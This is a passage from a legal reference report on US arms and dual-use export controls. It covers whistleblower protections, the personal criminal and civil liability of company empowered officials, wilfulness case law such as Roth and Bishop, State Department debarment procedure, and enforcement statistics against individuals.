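The Defense Contractor Whistleblower Protection Act is closer to the arms business. According to the National Law Review, Raytheon demoted a manager named Casias after he raised concerns about fraudulent reports on testing for a GPS programme. He won about $1 million, though his case did not involve exports. The law protects only certain kinds of complaint. *Retaliation Claim Under Law Protecting Defense Contractor Whistleblowers Cannot Go Forward* (Deschenaux, 2023) describes the case of a linguist working for a Pentagon contractor, who said her employer had fired her after she complained that someone had shoved her. An appeals court ruled that her claim could not go forward. An official who objects to a sale to the Danish army may have a similar problem if the sale has no connection to an American government contract.

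An insider can also sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and take a share of what the government recovers. A former quality-control manager at Swiss Automation, an Illinois parts maker, did this in 2022. His complaint was mainly about ITAR violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *An ITAR-ly Critical Reminder of Cybersecurity Requirements*, and the company eventually settled. The act also forbids retaliation, but it covers fraud against the government, which many export violations don't involve.

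Congress has considered a more direct remedy for Commerce-controlled goods. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would protect and reward whistleblowers under the law behind the EAR, according to the Senate's substitute text in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Senator Warner is one of the bill's sponsors, and the Office of Senator Warner (2026) says that it includes confidentiality guarantees and safeguards against retaliation. PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* reports that the House version would let employees sue over retaliation themselves, and that informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of a fine of more than $1 million if their tip led to it.

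The bill covers people who give information to BIS. It would do little for an empowered official who refuses to sign an application to the State Department. Even at a chip company, an employee who held a shipment and told only her boss might have to show that the bill also protects internal complaints.

### Compliance officers under a settlement

The State Department can create a more independent position when it settles a case. Its larger consent agreements often require the company to appoint a special compliance officer for part of the term. Boeing's February 2024 agreement, for example, required one from outside the company for at least 24 months. An outsider could not serve as Boeing's empowered official, because the ITAR require that official to be a direct employee.

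The employer appoints an ordinary empowered official and can withdraw the appointment. The company also pays for a special compliance officer, but State normally has to approve the choice, and the officer reports to State as well as to the company's leaders. When ITT's licence manager lost his reporting line to the general manager, his job gave him no one else to turn to, and he resigned. A special compliance officer in the same position could tell State in the next report, and the company would have to explain itself to the department that licenses its exports.

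That is a considerable advantage, but the officer's main job is to oversee the compliance programme, and control of the warehouse still depends on the company's own hold procedure. The appointment comes only after the company has got into trouble, and it ends after a fixed period.

State's terms also depend on what it knows when it negotiates. ITT's consent agreement of October 2004 covered the missing night-vision equipment and two other sets of violations, and imposed an $8 million penalty. In the agreement, State accepted that ITT had voluntarily disclosed all the facts. The Justice Department's investigators later concluded that ITT Defense's counsel and the outside lawyers had deliberately withheld some of them. State had decided not to refer the case of the missing equipment to prosecutors, partly because of the impression those letters gave.

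## How an individual becomes liable

ITT paid its $8 million penalty as a company, but the export rules prohibit conduct by any "person", including an employee. Employees can be liable for committing a violation, for doing so wilfully, for a false statement or omission in the paperwork, or for causing or helping with somebody else's violation. The government must prove something different about the employee's state of mind in each case, and what it can prove largely determines whether an empowered official risks a fine or prison.

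### Routes to liability and maximum penalties

Section 127.1 of the ITAR prohibits exporting a defence article without the required licence or breaking the terms of a licence. The rule does not mention intent or knowledge. A shipping manager who misreads a licence and sends too many night-vision tubes violates it, as does one who takes a bribe to send them. The State Department can impose a civil penalty on either, though it would presumably penalise the bribe-taker much more heavily. The basic prohibition in Part 764 of the EAR does not mention state of mind either.

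The same acts become crimes if the person commits them wilfully. Prosecutors then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the act and knew it was unlawful.

False statements can also bring civil or criminal liability. A person can break the ITAR's civil rule against using false or incomplete export documents without knowing about the falsehood. Wilfully making an untrue statement of a material fact in a licence application is a crime under the Arms Export Control Act. The ITAR also place such falsehoods under the general federal law against lying to the government, which carries up to five years in prison.

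Unlike Part 127 of the ITAR, the EAR require anyone who has made a statement to BIS to correct it in writing on receiving information from which "a reasonably prudent person" would know that a material fact has changed or may change. A signatory who was truthful when making a statement can therefore break the rule later by not correcting it.

The two sets of rules also differ on helping others violate them. The ITAR prohibits "knowingly or willfully" causing, aiding, inducing or permitting a violation. The EAR's civil rule omits "knowingly or willfully" and adds "approve" to the list of prohibited acts. On the text alone, a compliance officer at a chip company who approves an unlawful export in good faith could face a civil penalty, but the ITAR's rule on aiding would not cover an officer at an arms company who did the same.

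| Route | What the government must show | ITAR maximum | EAR maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil violation | The prohibited act | $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Wilful violation | The act, and knowledge that it was unlawful | $1 million, 20 years in prison, or both | $1 million, 20 years in prison, or both |
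| False statement or omission | A false or missing material fact in an export document, plus wilfulness for a crime | The civil or criminal maximum above | The civil or criminal maximum above |
| Causing or aiding | A contribution to another's violation; the ITAR also require knowledge or wilfulness | The civil or criminal maximum above | The civil maximum above, or the criminal one if wilful |

These maximums apply to each violation, so a series of shipments can multiply them. The EAR's dollar figure comes from the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, as it stood in August 2026. Agencies normally raise civil maximums every year, but the 2025 government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October price data needed for the calculation. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House budget director, Vought (2026), therefore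 told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. The instruction covers both departments' export penalties, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026).

For the Danish order of 400 night-vision tubes at $1.2 million, the civil maximum under either set of rules would be $2.4 million, twice the transaction value. If the violation concerned only the 40 spare tubes, worth $120,000, twice the value would be only $240,000. The fixed amounts would then apply, and the ITAR maximum would be more than three times the EAR maximum.

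Congress may reverse much of that difference. A bill introduced by Congressman Keith Self would raise the EAR's civil maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value, according to his office's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). A House committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025). Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September, as CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes. In February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, had asked for stronger deterrence. He said in testimony published by the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) that violators were exploiting his bureau's limited numbers.

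### Roth and the meaning of wilfulness

John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, took military research data to China after his university's export control officer had told him not to. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit explained what prosecutors had to prove about his knowledge.

In 2004 the US Air Force hired a Knoxville company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of small military drones. Roth owned a minority share of the company and worked on the project as a consultant. Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's and a principal of the company, told him what kind of Air Force funding the project had, and Roth knew this implied that export controls would apply. He signed a subcontract for the second phase that acknowledged the controls.

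Roth nevertheless proposed to employ a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai. Sherman objected, so they agreed that Dai would work at the university without access to the controlled data, but Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. When Dai was about to finish his doctorate, Roth wanted to replace him with an Iranian student. Sherman objected again, and Roth took the matter to a university administrator, Carolyn Webb. She was also worried about the data and sent him to Robin Witherspoon, the export control officer.

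Roth told Witherspoon that the project was military but that its subject was already public, which would have put the research outside the controls. She concluded that the data was controlled and told him so by email and phone. Dai left the project. Witherspoon knew that Roth was about to lecture in China and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad. Sherman got him to agree not to.

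In May 2006 Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report, more reports on a flash drive, and a laptop containing a proposal for another weapons project. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. But Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

Roth asked the judge to tell the jury to convict him only if he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The judge refused. He told the jurors they could convict only if Roth had "voluntarily and intentionally violated a known legal duty", and that negligence, accident or a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful would not be enough. The jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen illegal exports and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced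 to Four Years in Prison*.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions. It held that a defendant has to know that the export is unlawful but doesn't have to know that the item is on the Munitions List. It relied on *Bryan v. United States*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision about a man who dealt in guns without a licence. *Bryan* distinguished gun dealing from tax and banking offences, where the law is so technical that a person might break it while doing something apparently innocent. The Sixth Circuit thought that exporters of military technology are more like gun dealers, because such exporters are educated and have unusual access to weapons systems.

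That reasoning is less convincing for technical data than for weapons, because professors share reports with students every day, and doing so might well look innocent. The good-faith part of the jury instruction solves most of this problem. Jurors should have acquitted Roth if they believed he honestly thought the research was public, but Witherspoon's warnings made that very hard to believe.

The unopened laptop file is more troubling. Roth argued that he could not have known what the weapons proposal contained until he got home. The court replied that he had discussed the project with Sherman, that it used essentially the same technology, and that he knew the Boeing information in it was controlled. A jury could infer from this that he knew the file was controlled too. Leaving an attachment unopened will not necessarily protect an official.

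### Bishop, Mak and the disagreement over Gregg

Brian Bishop, a financial officer at the US embassy in Jordan, packed nearly 10,000 rounds of ammunition with his household goods in 2011. He signed an inventory that described the ammunition as weights. Movers found it in a Virginia warehouse before it left the country. About 7,500 rounds were on the Munitions List, and a judge, sitting without a jury, convicted Bishop of trying to export them without a licence. His sentence was two years' probation, with six months of home confinement, and a $25,000 fine.

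In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Brian Bishop* (2014), Bishop argued that he had known about a State Department policy against shipping ammunition, but not about a law. The court agreed that he had to know the export was illegal to be convicted, but rejected his argument that he also had to know why. It found enough evidence that he did know it was illegal. The South Carolina Law Review's *United States v. Bishop* (2014) lists the evidence, which included State Department training, a manual warning that improper shipment could lead to prison, and an email from the movers telling him that ammunition was prohibited.

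The Export Law Blog called the evidence of intent "pretty sketchy" because the training materials cited a regulation that in turn cited the Arms Export Control Act, and nothing suggested that Bishop had looked any of it up. That is a fair criticism of the training evidence. The false inventory is stronger evidence of intent, although an employee might also lie to hide a breach of office policy. When the movers told Bishop they had found the ammunition, he asked whether the State Department knew how much there was, which fits either explanation.

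A jury convicted Chi Mak of conspiring to break the export laws and attempting to export a defence article, in a case about information meant for China. Justia's *United States v. Mak* (2012) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the instructions on wilfulness, which did not require the jury to find that Mak had read or even knew of the specific regulations. But the government did have to prove that the documents were not already public. Roth had tried to raise public availability as a defence with Witherspoon.

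The Eighth Circuit's 1987 decision in *United States v. Gregg* seems to support the opposite view. The court approved an instruction telling jurors to acquit unless they were satisfied that the defendant knew the items were on the Munitions List and needed a licence. The Sixth Circuit read the decision as setting a stricter test. The Fourth Circuit thought the Eighth had only found the instruction acceptable, not required it in every case. The Fourth Circuit's reading seems better, because a court can approve an instruction that is more generous to the defendant than the law requires.

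Even setting Gregg aside, the courts do not entirely agree on whether liability requires knowledge of the Munitions List. In *United States of America v. Pheerayuth Burden* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that most appeals courts do not require it. The court named a 1981 Fifth Circuit decision and a 2015 Seventh Circuit decision as exceptions, and noted that neither had considered the relevant Supreme Court cases.

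The disagreement would seldom help an empowered official, because she has usually just signed an application for a Munitions List item. It could matter if she thinks the item is on the Commerce Department's list and needs a Commerce licence, but lets it ship without one. Most courts could convict her under the arms export law, since she knew the export was illegal. A court that required her to know the item was on the Munitions List could not, though prosecutors might still charge her with attempting to violate the EAR.

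Burden's own case concerned a different limit on wilfulness. Pheerayuth Burden ran a business that shipped rifle magazines and a grenade-launcher mount to Thailand. He had hidden gun parts among other goods and falsified customs forms, but said he was trying to fool Thai customs. The D.C. Circuit vacated his conviction because the government had deported an important witness without trying to secure his return for the trial. It also advised that a new jury should be told it could convict only if Burden knew the *American export* was illegal. Likewise, showing that an official had helped a customer evade Danish tax would not be enough to prove that she wilfully exported arms.

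### One order, four officials

Suppose the New Hampshire company's sales manager knows that the Danish goggle-maker will sell 40 of the 400 tubes to a private security firm in Copenhagen, but the application names only the army. The empowered official's liability depends on what she knew when she signed the application.

If the sales manager deceived her with a forged email about army spares, she has not committed a crime. She did not know that the application was false, and under the instruction in Roth's case a good-faith mistake is not wilful. She could still be civilly liable, because the rule against using false documents makes no exception for honest signatories. She could argue that the company used the application and she only signed it. State would also have little reason to pursue someone who had asked the right question and kept the answer.

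A careless official might never have compared the army's contract for 360 tubes with the order for 400. Carelessness is not wilfulness either, so she should not go to prison. The ITAR's rule on aiding would not apply because she helped unknowingly. But State would have a much better reason to impose a civil penalty on her, since the discrepancy was in her own file.

The hardest case is an official who notices warning signs, such as the extra tubes and a colleague's mention of a customer in Copenhagen, but signs without asking about them. Prosecutors could use a doctrine called wilful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. As the Supreme Court described it in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Failing to ask a question is weak evidence of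 a deliberate step, while telling the sales manager "Don't put that in an email" would be much stronger evidence.

The Roth decision does not settle how courts should treat her, because Witherspoon had told Roth directly that the data was controlled. But prosecutors might not need the doctrine, because they could argue that the circumstances show she actually knew, as they did about Roth's unopened file. The Commerce Department's EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, which matters most for chip resales.

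Finally, an official who knows about the security firm and signs anyway has wilfully made an untrue statement in a licence application. If she and the sales manager agreed on the plan, they have probably also conspired to violate the act. It would make no difference that the sales manager thought of the plan, or that she earned nothing from the sale.

An empowered official who learns the truth about an export only after State has issued the licence cannot be charged with making a false statement, because her application was honest. If she then helps to prepare the shipping papers, she is knowingly aiding an illegal export. If she does nothing, the government might say that she "permitted" it. That word arguably requires some power to prevent the export, which § 120.67 does not give her. If her company lets her hold shipments, she can stop the violation, but she is also easier to blame if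 she lets the goods go.

Holding the title is not an offence in any of these cases. The ITAR make a licence holder responsible for what its employees and agents do with exported goods abroad, but the licence holder is normally the company. Part 127 has no similar rule for the person who signed the application. The government has to connect the official to a violation through something she did, or perhaps failed to do.

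The title is useful evidence of what an official knew about the law, though. An empowered official by definition understands the export laws and the penalties for breaking them, so she will find it harder than Bishop did to say that she thought something was only against office policy. But her appointment letter does not prove that she knew what the goggle-maker planned to do with 40 tubes. Prosecutors need emails, witnesses or a suspicious pattern of conduct to show that. Much of the evidence in Roth's case came from the people who had warned him, and an official who puts her objections in writing may also help to convict a colleague who ignores them.

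### Debarment and Part 128

An official may fear debarment more than a fine, because it could end her career. A debarred person may not take part, directly or indirectly, in any activity subject to the ITAR, which would rule out most of an arms export specialist's work. Others may not knowingly involve her in a transaction subject to the ITAR, if she might benefit from it, without telling the State Department and getting its written permission.

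A conviction for violating the Arms Export Control Act, or for conspiring to violate it, leads to statutory debarment. The State Department's policy is to debar the person for three years from the conviction. It holds no separate hearing, because a court has already found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The debarment does not end automatically after three years. The person must apply for reinstatement and be approved.

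State can also debar someone without a conviction. This administrative debarment requires a violation serious enough to suggest that the person "cannot be relied upon to comply" in the future. It too generally lasts three years, and reinstatement is not automatic. State has used it against an individual (U.S. Department of State, *Administrative Debarment of LeAnne Lesmeister*, 2013).

The procedure for contested cases is in the eCFR's *Part 128—Administrative Procedures*. DDTC officials, with the agreement of State's lawyers, send a charging letter that sets out the facts and the rules at issue. The person has 30 days to answer and can hire a lawyer. She must respond to each allegation, because State treats any she does not deny as admitted, unless she says she lacks the knowledge to respond. If she wants an oral hearing, she must request one in writing, either with her answer or within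 seven days of serving it.

The case goes to an administrative law judge, a hearing officer whom the State Department appoints. The judge can order witnesses to attend and require documents. DDTC may withhold information or provide only a summary on national security grounds. However, the judge can dismiss the charges if DDTC fails to provide information that the defence needs and cannot get elsewhere.

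If the judge finds a violation, the judge recommends what to do about it, but the Assistant Secretary of State for Political-Military Affairs decides. The person then has 30 days to appeal to an Under Secretary of State, and can argue that the findings lack substantial evidence, that a harmful legal error was made, or that the order is arbitrary. The debarment stays in force during the appeal, and the Under Secretary's decision is final.

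The State Department brings the charge, appoints the judge, decides the case and hears the appeal. Part 128 also excludes these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies in court. The department justifies this on the ground that arms exports are a matter of foreign policy. That is a reasonable argument for letting it refuse a licence to a foreign army, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether a compliance manager in the United States lied on a form.

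Many people would prefer to settle. If they do so before State serves a charging letter, the Assistant Secretary approves the agreement without a judge. Nobody can appeal or reopen a settled case.

Commerce has similar powers over goods under the EAR. BIS can deny someone export privileges, and can ban consultants, lawyers and other representatives from appearing before it. A conviction under the arms export law can lead to bans from both State and Commerce. BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges* shows that Bishop's conviction led to a Commerce ban, although his ammunition was on State's list.

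### Does self-reporting protect the employee?

The law firm McGuireWoods (2014) reported that the Justice Department's policy at the time was generally not to prosecute companies that made complete, voluntary disclosures, but that this policy did not apply to individuals.

The firm contrasted Bishop with Esterline, an aerospace company that had disclosed hundreds of ITAR violations. Esterline settled with State for $20 million in 2014. State suspended half on condition that the company spend it on compliance, and did not debar the company. The comparison probably overstates how much disclosure helped, since Bishop had hidden his ammunition from the movers, while State attributed Esterline's violations to poor oversight.

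The Justice Department now has a department-wide policy on self-disclosure, which *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) describes as a possible safe harbour for companies. There is no sign that the department has extended this leniency to their employees, but the newer policy may differ from the 2014 position. An official should check the newer policy's terms on individuals before relying on it.

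Disclosure to the licensing departments gives even less assurance. DDTC and BIS can each reduce their own penalties for a voluntary disclosure but still refer the case to prosecutors. They would tell the Justice Department that the disclosure was voluntary, but prosecutors do not have to give that any weight.

A company's disclosure can also make things worse for the official. DDTC expects the company to say whether the violation was intentional and how well the person responsible knew the export rules, and an empowered official usually knows them very well. The company can earn credit by describing her mistake in detail, and it has a strong incentive to blame the violation on one employee rather than on management. She should therefore consider hiring her own lawyer before she certifies the company's account, since the company's lawyer represents the company.

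## Enforcement cases against individuals

Under Part 127, the State Department can fine an empowered official more than a million dollars for one violation and ban her from the trade. But it has penalised few individuals whom a court had not already convicted. Most of those few owned the business involved or worked for a foreign firm outside the licensing system, and it is hard to find one who was clearly an empowered official punished for what she signed.

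### A consultant and his clients' signatures

Henry Lavery ran Security Assistance International, a consultancy that applied for export licences on behalf of other companies. According to the State Department's *Debarment Involving Henry L. Lavery III and Security Assistance International, Inc* (2007), the department alleged that between 1993 and 1999 he submitted applications with falsified applicant signatures. The department also accused him of obtaining licences for unregistered firms, keeping inadequate records and brokering arms deals without permission.

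Lavery settled in June 1999. He agreed to pay $10,000, register as a broker, reconstruct his export records and set up a compliance programme. He also had to stay out of arms exports until State restored his privileges, which it did in August 2001.

In July 2005 the department's compliance office reviewed his programme and found many of the old problems. Two years earlier he had applied to temporarily export night-vision equipment for an unregistered company. He could not produce complete records of his current exports, and he had broken a licence condition that required proof of export. In December 2006 he signed a second consent agreement, which debarred him and his firm for a year.

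That year was a minimum, because Lavery had to apply for reinstatement and show that he had fixed the problems. The State Department's *List of Administratively Debarred Parties* (2011) still included his name almost four years after he could first have applied. He may never have applied, the department may have turned him down, or the web page may have been out of date.

Lavery could not have been his clients' empowered official, because the ITAR require the applicant to employ that person directly. The falsified signatures presumably appeared where a client's own official should have signed. If so, State punished him for bypassing that role. Had a client's official seen the form, she might have asked why an unregistered firm was applying for a licence.

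### An owner and his company

Leonid Volfson was the chief executive, president and sole owner of Torrey Pines Logic, a small San Diego company that made electro-optical equipment. In January 2022 he and the company settled five alleged violations for $840,000. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes the charges.

Someone tried to take two thermal imaging systems to Singapore in carry-on luggage. Customs officers seized them because the company, Torrey Pines, could not show that it had permission to export them. Torrey Pines argued that the systems were not defence articles, but the State Department ruled that they were, and upheld the ruling on appeal.

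Another charge arose from a product that the company had treated as subject to the Commerce Department's rules. Commerce had classified one version for a sister company, but later doubted that it had jurisdiction over the product and suggested asking State. State took nearly a year and a half to decide that every version was a defence article. Torrey Pines said that it had treated one version as ITAR-controlled while it waited, but its invoices showed that it had exported that version 13 times during the wait without State's permission.

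State also accused Torrey Pines of taking part in ITAR business while ineligible, exporting a defence article to Japan without permission, and failing to keep records. Its unauthorised exports went to countries including Russia, Lebanon and China, according to WorldECR's *DDTC posts details of Torrey Pines Logic settlement* (2022).

State suspended half of the penalty so that Torrey Pines could spend the money on compliance. The company had to stop most ITAR-controlled activities for three years but could continue some limited manufacturing. Rubenfeld (2022), in *California Firm Reaches Settlement Over U.S. Defense Export Control Violations*, reports that the penalty applied to Volfson as well as the company. As sole owner, Volfson would have borne the company's fine anyway, but naming him made it harder for him to close the company and leave the debt unpaid.

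Volfson may have been the company's empowered official, since a chief executive has the necessary management authority and a small firm has few other candidates. But Miller & Chevalier describes him only by his business titles, and most of the charges concerned exports for which nobody had applied for a licence. His position as owner is enough to explain the case.

### American hackers in the Emirates

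Marc Baier worked for CyberPoint, an American company that provided cyber services to the government of the United Arab Emirates under State Department approvals. In late 2015 and early 2016, the Emirati government moved the work to DarkMatter, a local competitor. DarkMatter hired several of CyberPoint's American managers at higher pay, and they continued the work in the same building and at the same terminals.

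CyberPoint's employees and lawyers had told Baier that he would need his own DDTC approval to do this work at DarkMatter, but he never applied for it. According to the State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter*, he became the senior American executive in a group that broke into computers and phones to gather intelligence for the Emirati government. He created hacking systems that could reach tens of millions of devices without the victim clicking on anything.

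The Justice Department acted first, entering into a deferred prosecution agreement with Baier and two colleagues, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, in September 2021. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but do not pursue them if the defendants keep to the terms. The three agreed to pay $1.685 million in total, according to *Export Controls* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Baier admitted the facts under oath.

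State then charged him with a single violation, providing defence services without permission from January 2016 to November 2019. State held against him that he had not disclosed the violation and that it would have refused to license some of the work. It could have sought a fine of up to $1,272,251, but the consent agreement he signed in June 2022 imposed a three-year debarment and no fine. Under the agreement he neither admitted nor denied the allegations, which is odd given what he had already told prosecutors.

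Adams accepted the same ban, although he had left the hacking operation two years before Baier did. The State Department charged Gericke with one violation covering about four months, a period that ended when he stopped being a US person under the ITAR.

Baier was not acting as an empowered official either. He was not registered with DDTC and submitted no application, so there was nothing for such an official to sign. CyberPoint would have needed an empowered official to request its approvals. The company warned Baier, much as the university's export control officer warned Roth, but his former colleagues could do little more once he had changed employers.

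### What became of employees at ITT, FLIR and Boeing

State's settlements with large companies contain little information about what happened to the employees who broke the rules on the companies' behalf. After its 2004 settlement with State, ITT pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2007 and agreed to pay $100 million. It is unclear whether the manager who ordered the unlicensed shipment in 1998, or any other ITT manager, ever faced a personal penalty.

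FLIR Systems, which makes thermal cameras, settled with the State Department for $30 million in 2018. The department alleged that FLIR had given controlled equipment or data to employees who were dual nationals of countries such as Iran and Cuba, at 22 facilities outside the United States. It suspended half of the penalty and gave the company four years to pay most of the rest. *FLIR fined $30M under ITAR rules* (2018) mentions two outside audits and a special compliance official, but no action against an employee. FLIR's shares rose slightly, and the whole penalty was about 0.4 per cent of the company's market value, so shareholders had little reason to demand that anybody resign.

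Boeing's 2024 settlement comes closer to the work of an empowered official. *DDTC Goes Back-To-Basics in Boeing Settlement* (Wedgeworth and Kyle, 2024) reports that the company agreed to a $51 million penalty for 199 violations, and that State suspended $24 million of it. Many of the violations involved staff and contractors abroad downloading technical data. But DDTC also described a trade compliance specialist's conduct, according to *Boeing Settles US Export Control Probe With $51M Fine, Compliance Commitments* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The respondent was Boeing, and what happened to the specialist is not public.

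Island Pyrochemical, a New York chemical supplier with fewer than 100 employees, settled a case in 2023 involving ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel (Mondaq's *State Department Publishes Third Consent Agreement of the Year*). The State Department alleged that the company had misrepresented material facts on export licence applications and brokered material from China without permission. The company agreed to pay $850,000 and appoint a special compliance officer (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$850,000 Penalty, Substantial Compliance Measures Required for Export Violations*).

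Someone must have signed those applications, and under the ITAR it should have been the company's empowered official. That official may have believed the statements or known they were false, but in either case the company agreed to pay. State had also held the company responsible, rather than the individual, over R.E. Darling's unqualified official.

State often knows more about the employees than it publishes. According to GAO, a company that State directs to disclose a violation must describe any disciplinary action it took. DDTC's files therefore probably contain records of many dismissals and reprimands, and some of the disciplined employees may have been empowered officials.

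### Counting the respondents

DDTC publishes its consent agreements on its website. OpenSanctions, which compiles lists of sanctions and enforcement actions, copies the respondents' names into a database. A June 2026 copy of its summary page, *US DDTC Penalties & Oversight Agreements JSON*, gives 69 names. It labels 60 of them as "legal entities", eight as companies, one as an organisation and none as a person.

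Even so, the 69 may not all be companies. OpenSanctions says the database also covers individuals, and its labels are loose. For example, it labels Boeing a company but RTX, the defence group that owns Raytheon, a legal entity. A few of the other 60 could therefore be people, although the 15 names shown as the latest additions are all businesses.

From January 2022 to August 2026, nine companies and four individuals (Volfson, Baier, Adams and Gericke) reached settlements, according to a separate count made for this reference from State Department documents and reports by law firms and the trade press.

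Torrey Pines, Island Pyrochemical and Boeing are three of the companies that have settled. Miller & Chevalier reports a settlement in May 2023 with VTA Telecom, the American subsidiary of a Vietnamese firm. Island Pyrochemical's settlement was the third that year, so there must have been one more besides these two. RTX agreed in 2024 to pay $200 million over 750 violations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 million penalty for hundreds of export violations*. Precision Castparts, which makes metal parts for aircraft, settled for $3 million (JD Supra's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations*).

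The two latest settlements are each for $36 million. GE Aerospace settled 116 alleged violations in April 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 Million Penalty, Compliance Measures Imposed for Export Violations*. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems settled 104 alleged violations in August, including 38 exports of technical data to China (Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026)). Another settlement that attracted little attention may be missing here.

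| Record | Date | Individuals | Companies and other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' copy of DDTC's settlements | June 2026 | None labelled as a person | 69, some of which could be individuals |
| Settlements found in documents and news reports | January 2022 to August 2026 | 4 | 9 |
| DDTC's list of administrative debarments | 28 September 2011 | 2 | 3 |
| State's notice of debarments after convictions | 15 June 2023 | 10 | 0 |

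The two individuals on the 2011 list are Lavery and David Menashe, whom State debarred along with a company called Kam-Tech Systems.

Companies mostly pay penalties, while individuals are more likely to lose the right to trade. In fiscal years 2013 to 2021, the State Department reached 16 consent agreements with penalties totalling $145.7 million. According to GAO, the department chose not to debar in 15 cases and relaxed an older ban in the other, so none of the agreements seems to have imposed a new debarment. A ban on a company such as Boeing would also hurt the American armed forces, which buy from it, but there is no similar reason to avoid banning a consultant.

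The State Department can restrict part of a large group rather than all of it. When BAE Systems' British parent settled for $79 million in 2011, the department adopted a policy of denying new licences involving three of its affiliates outside the United States (Mondaq's *BAE Systems Settles Civil Charges of ITAR Violations for $79 Million*).

### Convictions

Criminal cases against individuals are much more common. In the same nine years, the Justice Department charged 417 defendants with violating the Arms Export Control Act, according to GAO. Of the 381 whose outcomes were known, 222 pleaded guilty, 134 had the charges dismissed and 25 went to trial. The number of people prosecuted for illegal arms exports is probably higher, because prosecutors often charge fraud or sanctions offences, which are easier to prove.

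Many of these defendants were traders or smugglers who did not work in anything like a compliance department. David Kelley sold night-vision devices, mainly on eBay, through a business called Optical Solutions and More. He pleaded guilty to illegal exports and went to prison for 18 months, according to the Justice Department. In another case, recorded in the *Export Case Fact Sheet*, prosecutors accused a group of conspiring to send thermal scopes to Belarus.

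Kelley had signed agreements with manufacturers acknowledging the ITAR's restrictions. Such agreements can help prove wilfulness, which officials told GAO is hard to establish without documents. An empowered official's appointment letter could be used in the same way.

Executives of established companies have also been prosecuted. Phil Pascoe and another senior executive of Quadrant Magnetics, a Kentucky manufacturer, pleaded guilty to ITAR violations involving technical data sent to an affiliate in China (Volkov Law Group's *Quadrant Magnetics Executives Plead Guilty to ITAR Violations*).

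Joe Sery was the owner and chief executive of Tungsten Heavy Powder & Parts, the company that Pazos later sued over his dismissal. In June 2022 Sery pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included exporting defence articles to China and India without a licence. He admitted having training in export control law, according to ICE's *San Diego businessman pleads guilty to conspiring to violate US export control*.

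Sery could easily have been the company's empowered official, given his position and training, but it is unclear whether he was. Even if he was, his offence was exporting without licences, so his case would not be an example of an official punished for certifying something false.

Sery was also one of ten convicted people whose debarment State announced in the Federal Register (2023). Debarment usually lasts three years from the conviction, but the notice also refers to three years from its publication in June 2023. If the period runs from publication, Hany Veletanlic, whom a court in Washington state sentenced in January 2020, would be barred until at least June 2026 unless State reinstated him early, which he could request after one year. The notice lists names and courts but not job titles, so it does not show whether any of the ten signed licence applications as part of their job.

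### Looking for a penalised signatory

None of these cases is a confirmed example of State or a court penalising an empowered official for conduct in that role. LeAnne Lesmeister, whom State debarred administratively in 2013, may be the closest match, because she appears to have worked in export compliance. But someone can work in compliance without holding the written appointment as an empowered official, and many compliance employees never sign an application.

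Finding no cases against empowered officials is only limited evidence that none have faced consequences. Charging letters and press releases describe people as chief executives or managers and may not mention that they were also empowered officials, so a search for that title will miss them. Companies can dismiss an official privately, and a settlement with the official may forbid either side to discuss it. Courts seal some cases. DDTC can also close a disclosure without a penalty, and the public may never learn of the violation.

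Still, a string of well-publicised prosecutions of signatories would be hard to miss, because law firms that advise exporters would have written about each one, as they did about Boeing and Torrey Pines. Such cases therefore seem to be rare, though there may be some.

### Deterred, or out of reach?

The optimistic explanation for why so few officials are punished is that the threat of punishment works. An official who could go to prison for a knowingly false statement reads the purchase order more carefully and refuses to sign if it looks wrong. The company then corrects the application or drops the sale, so no violation reaches DDTC.

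According to GAO, State received 8,547 voluntary disclosures of possible violations from companies in fiscal years 2013 to 2021, and these made up an average of 94 per cent of the cases that its compliance office opened. An empowered official often signed the disclosure. However, a company can expect a smaller penalty if it discloses, so the number of disclosures may reflect the company's incentives more than the official's fear of prison.

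The number of voluntary disclosures also fell by more than two-thirds, from 1,936 in 2013 to 601 in 2021. More careful officials might explain some of this decline. But the reform that began in 2013 moved many items from State's list to Commerce's, so arms companies had fewer exports that could violate the ITAR. Companies may also have become less willing to report small mistakes. The figures do not show how much each of these factors contributed.

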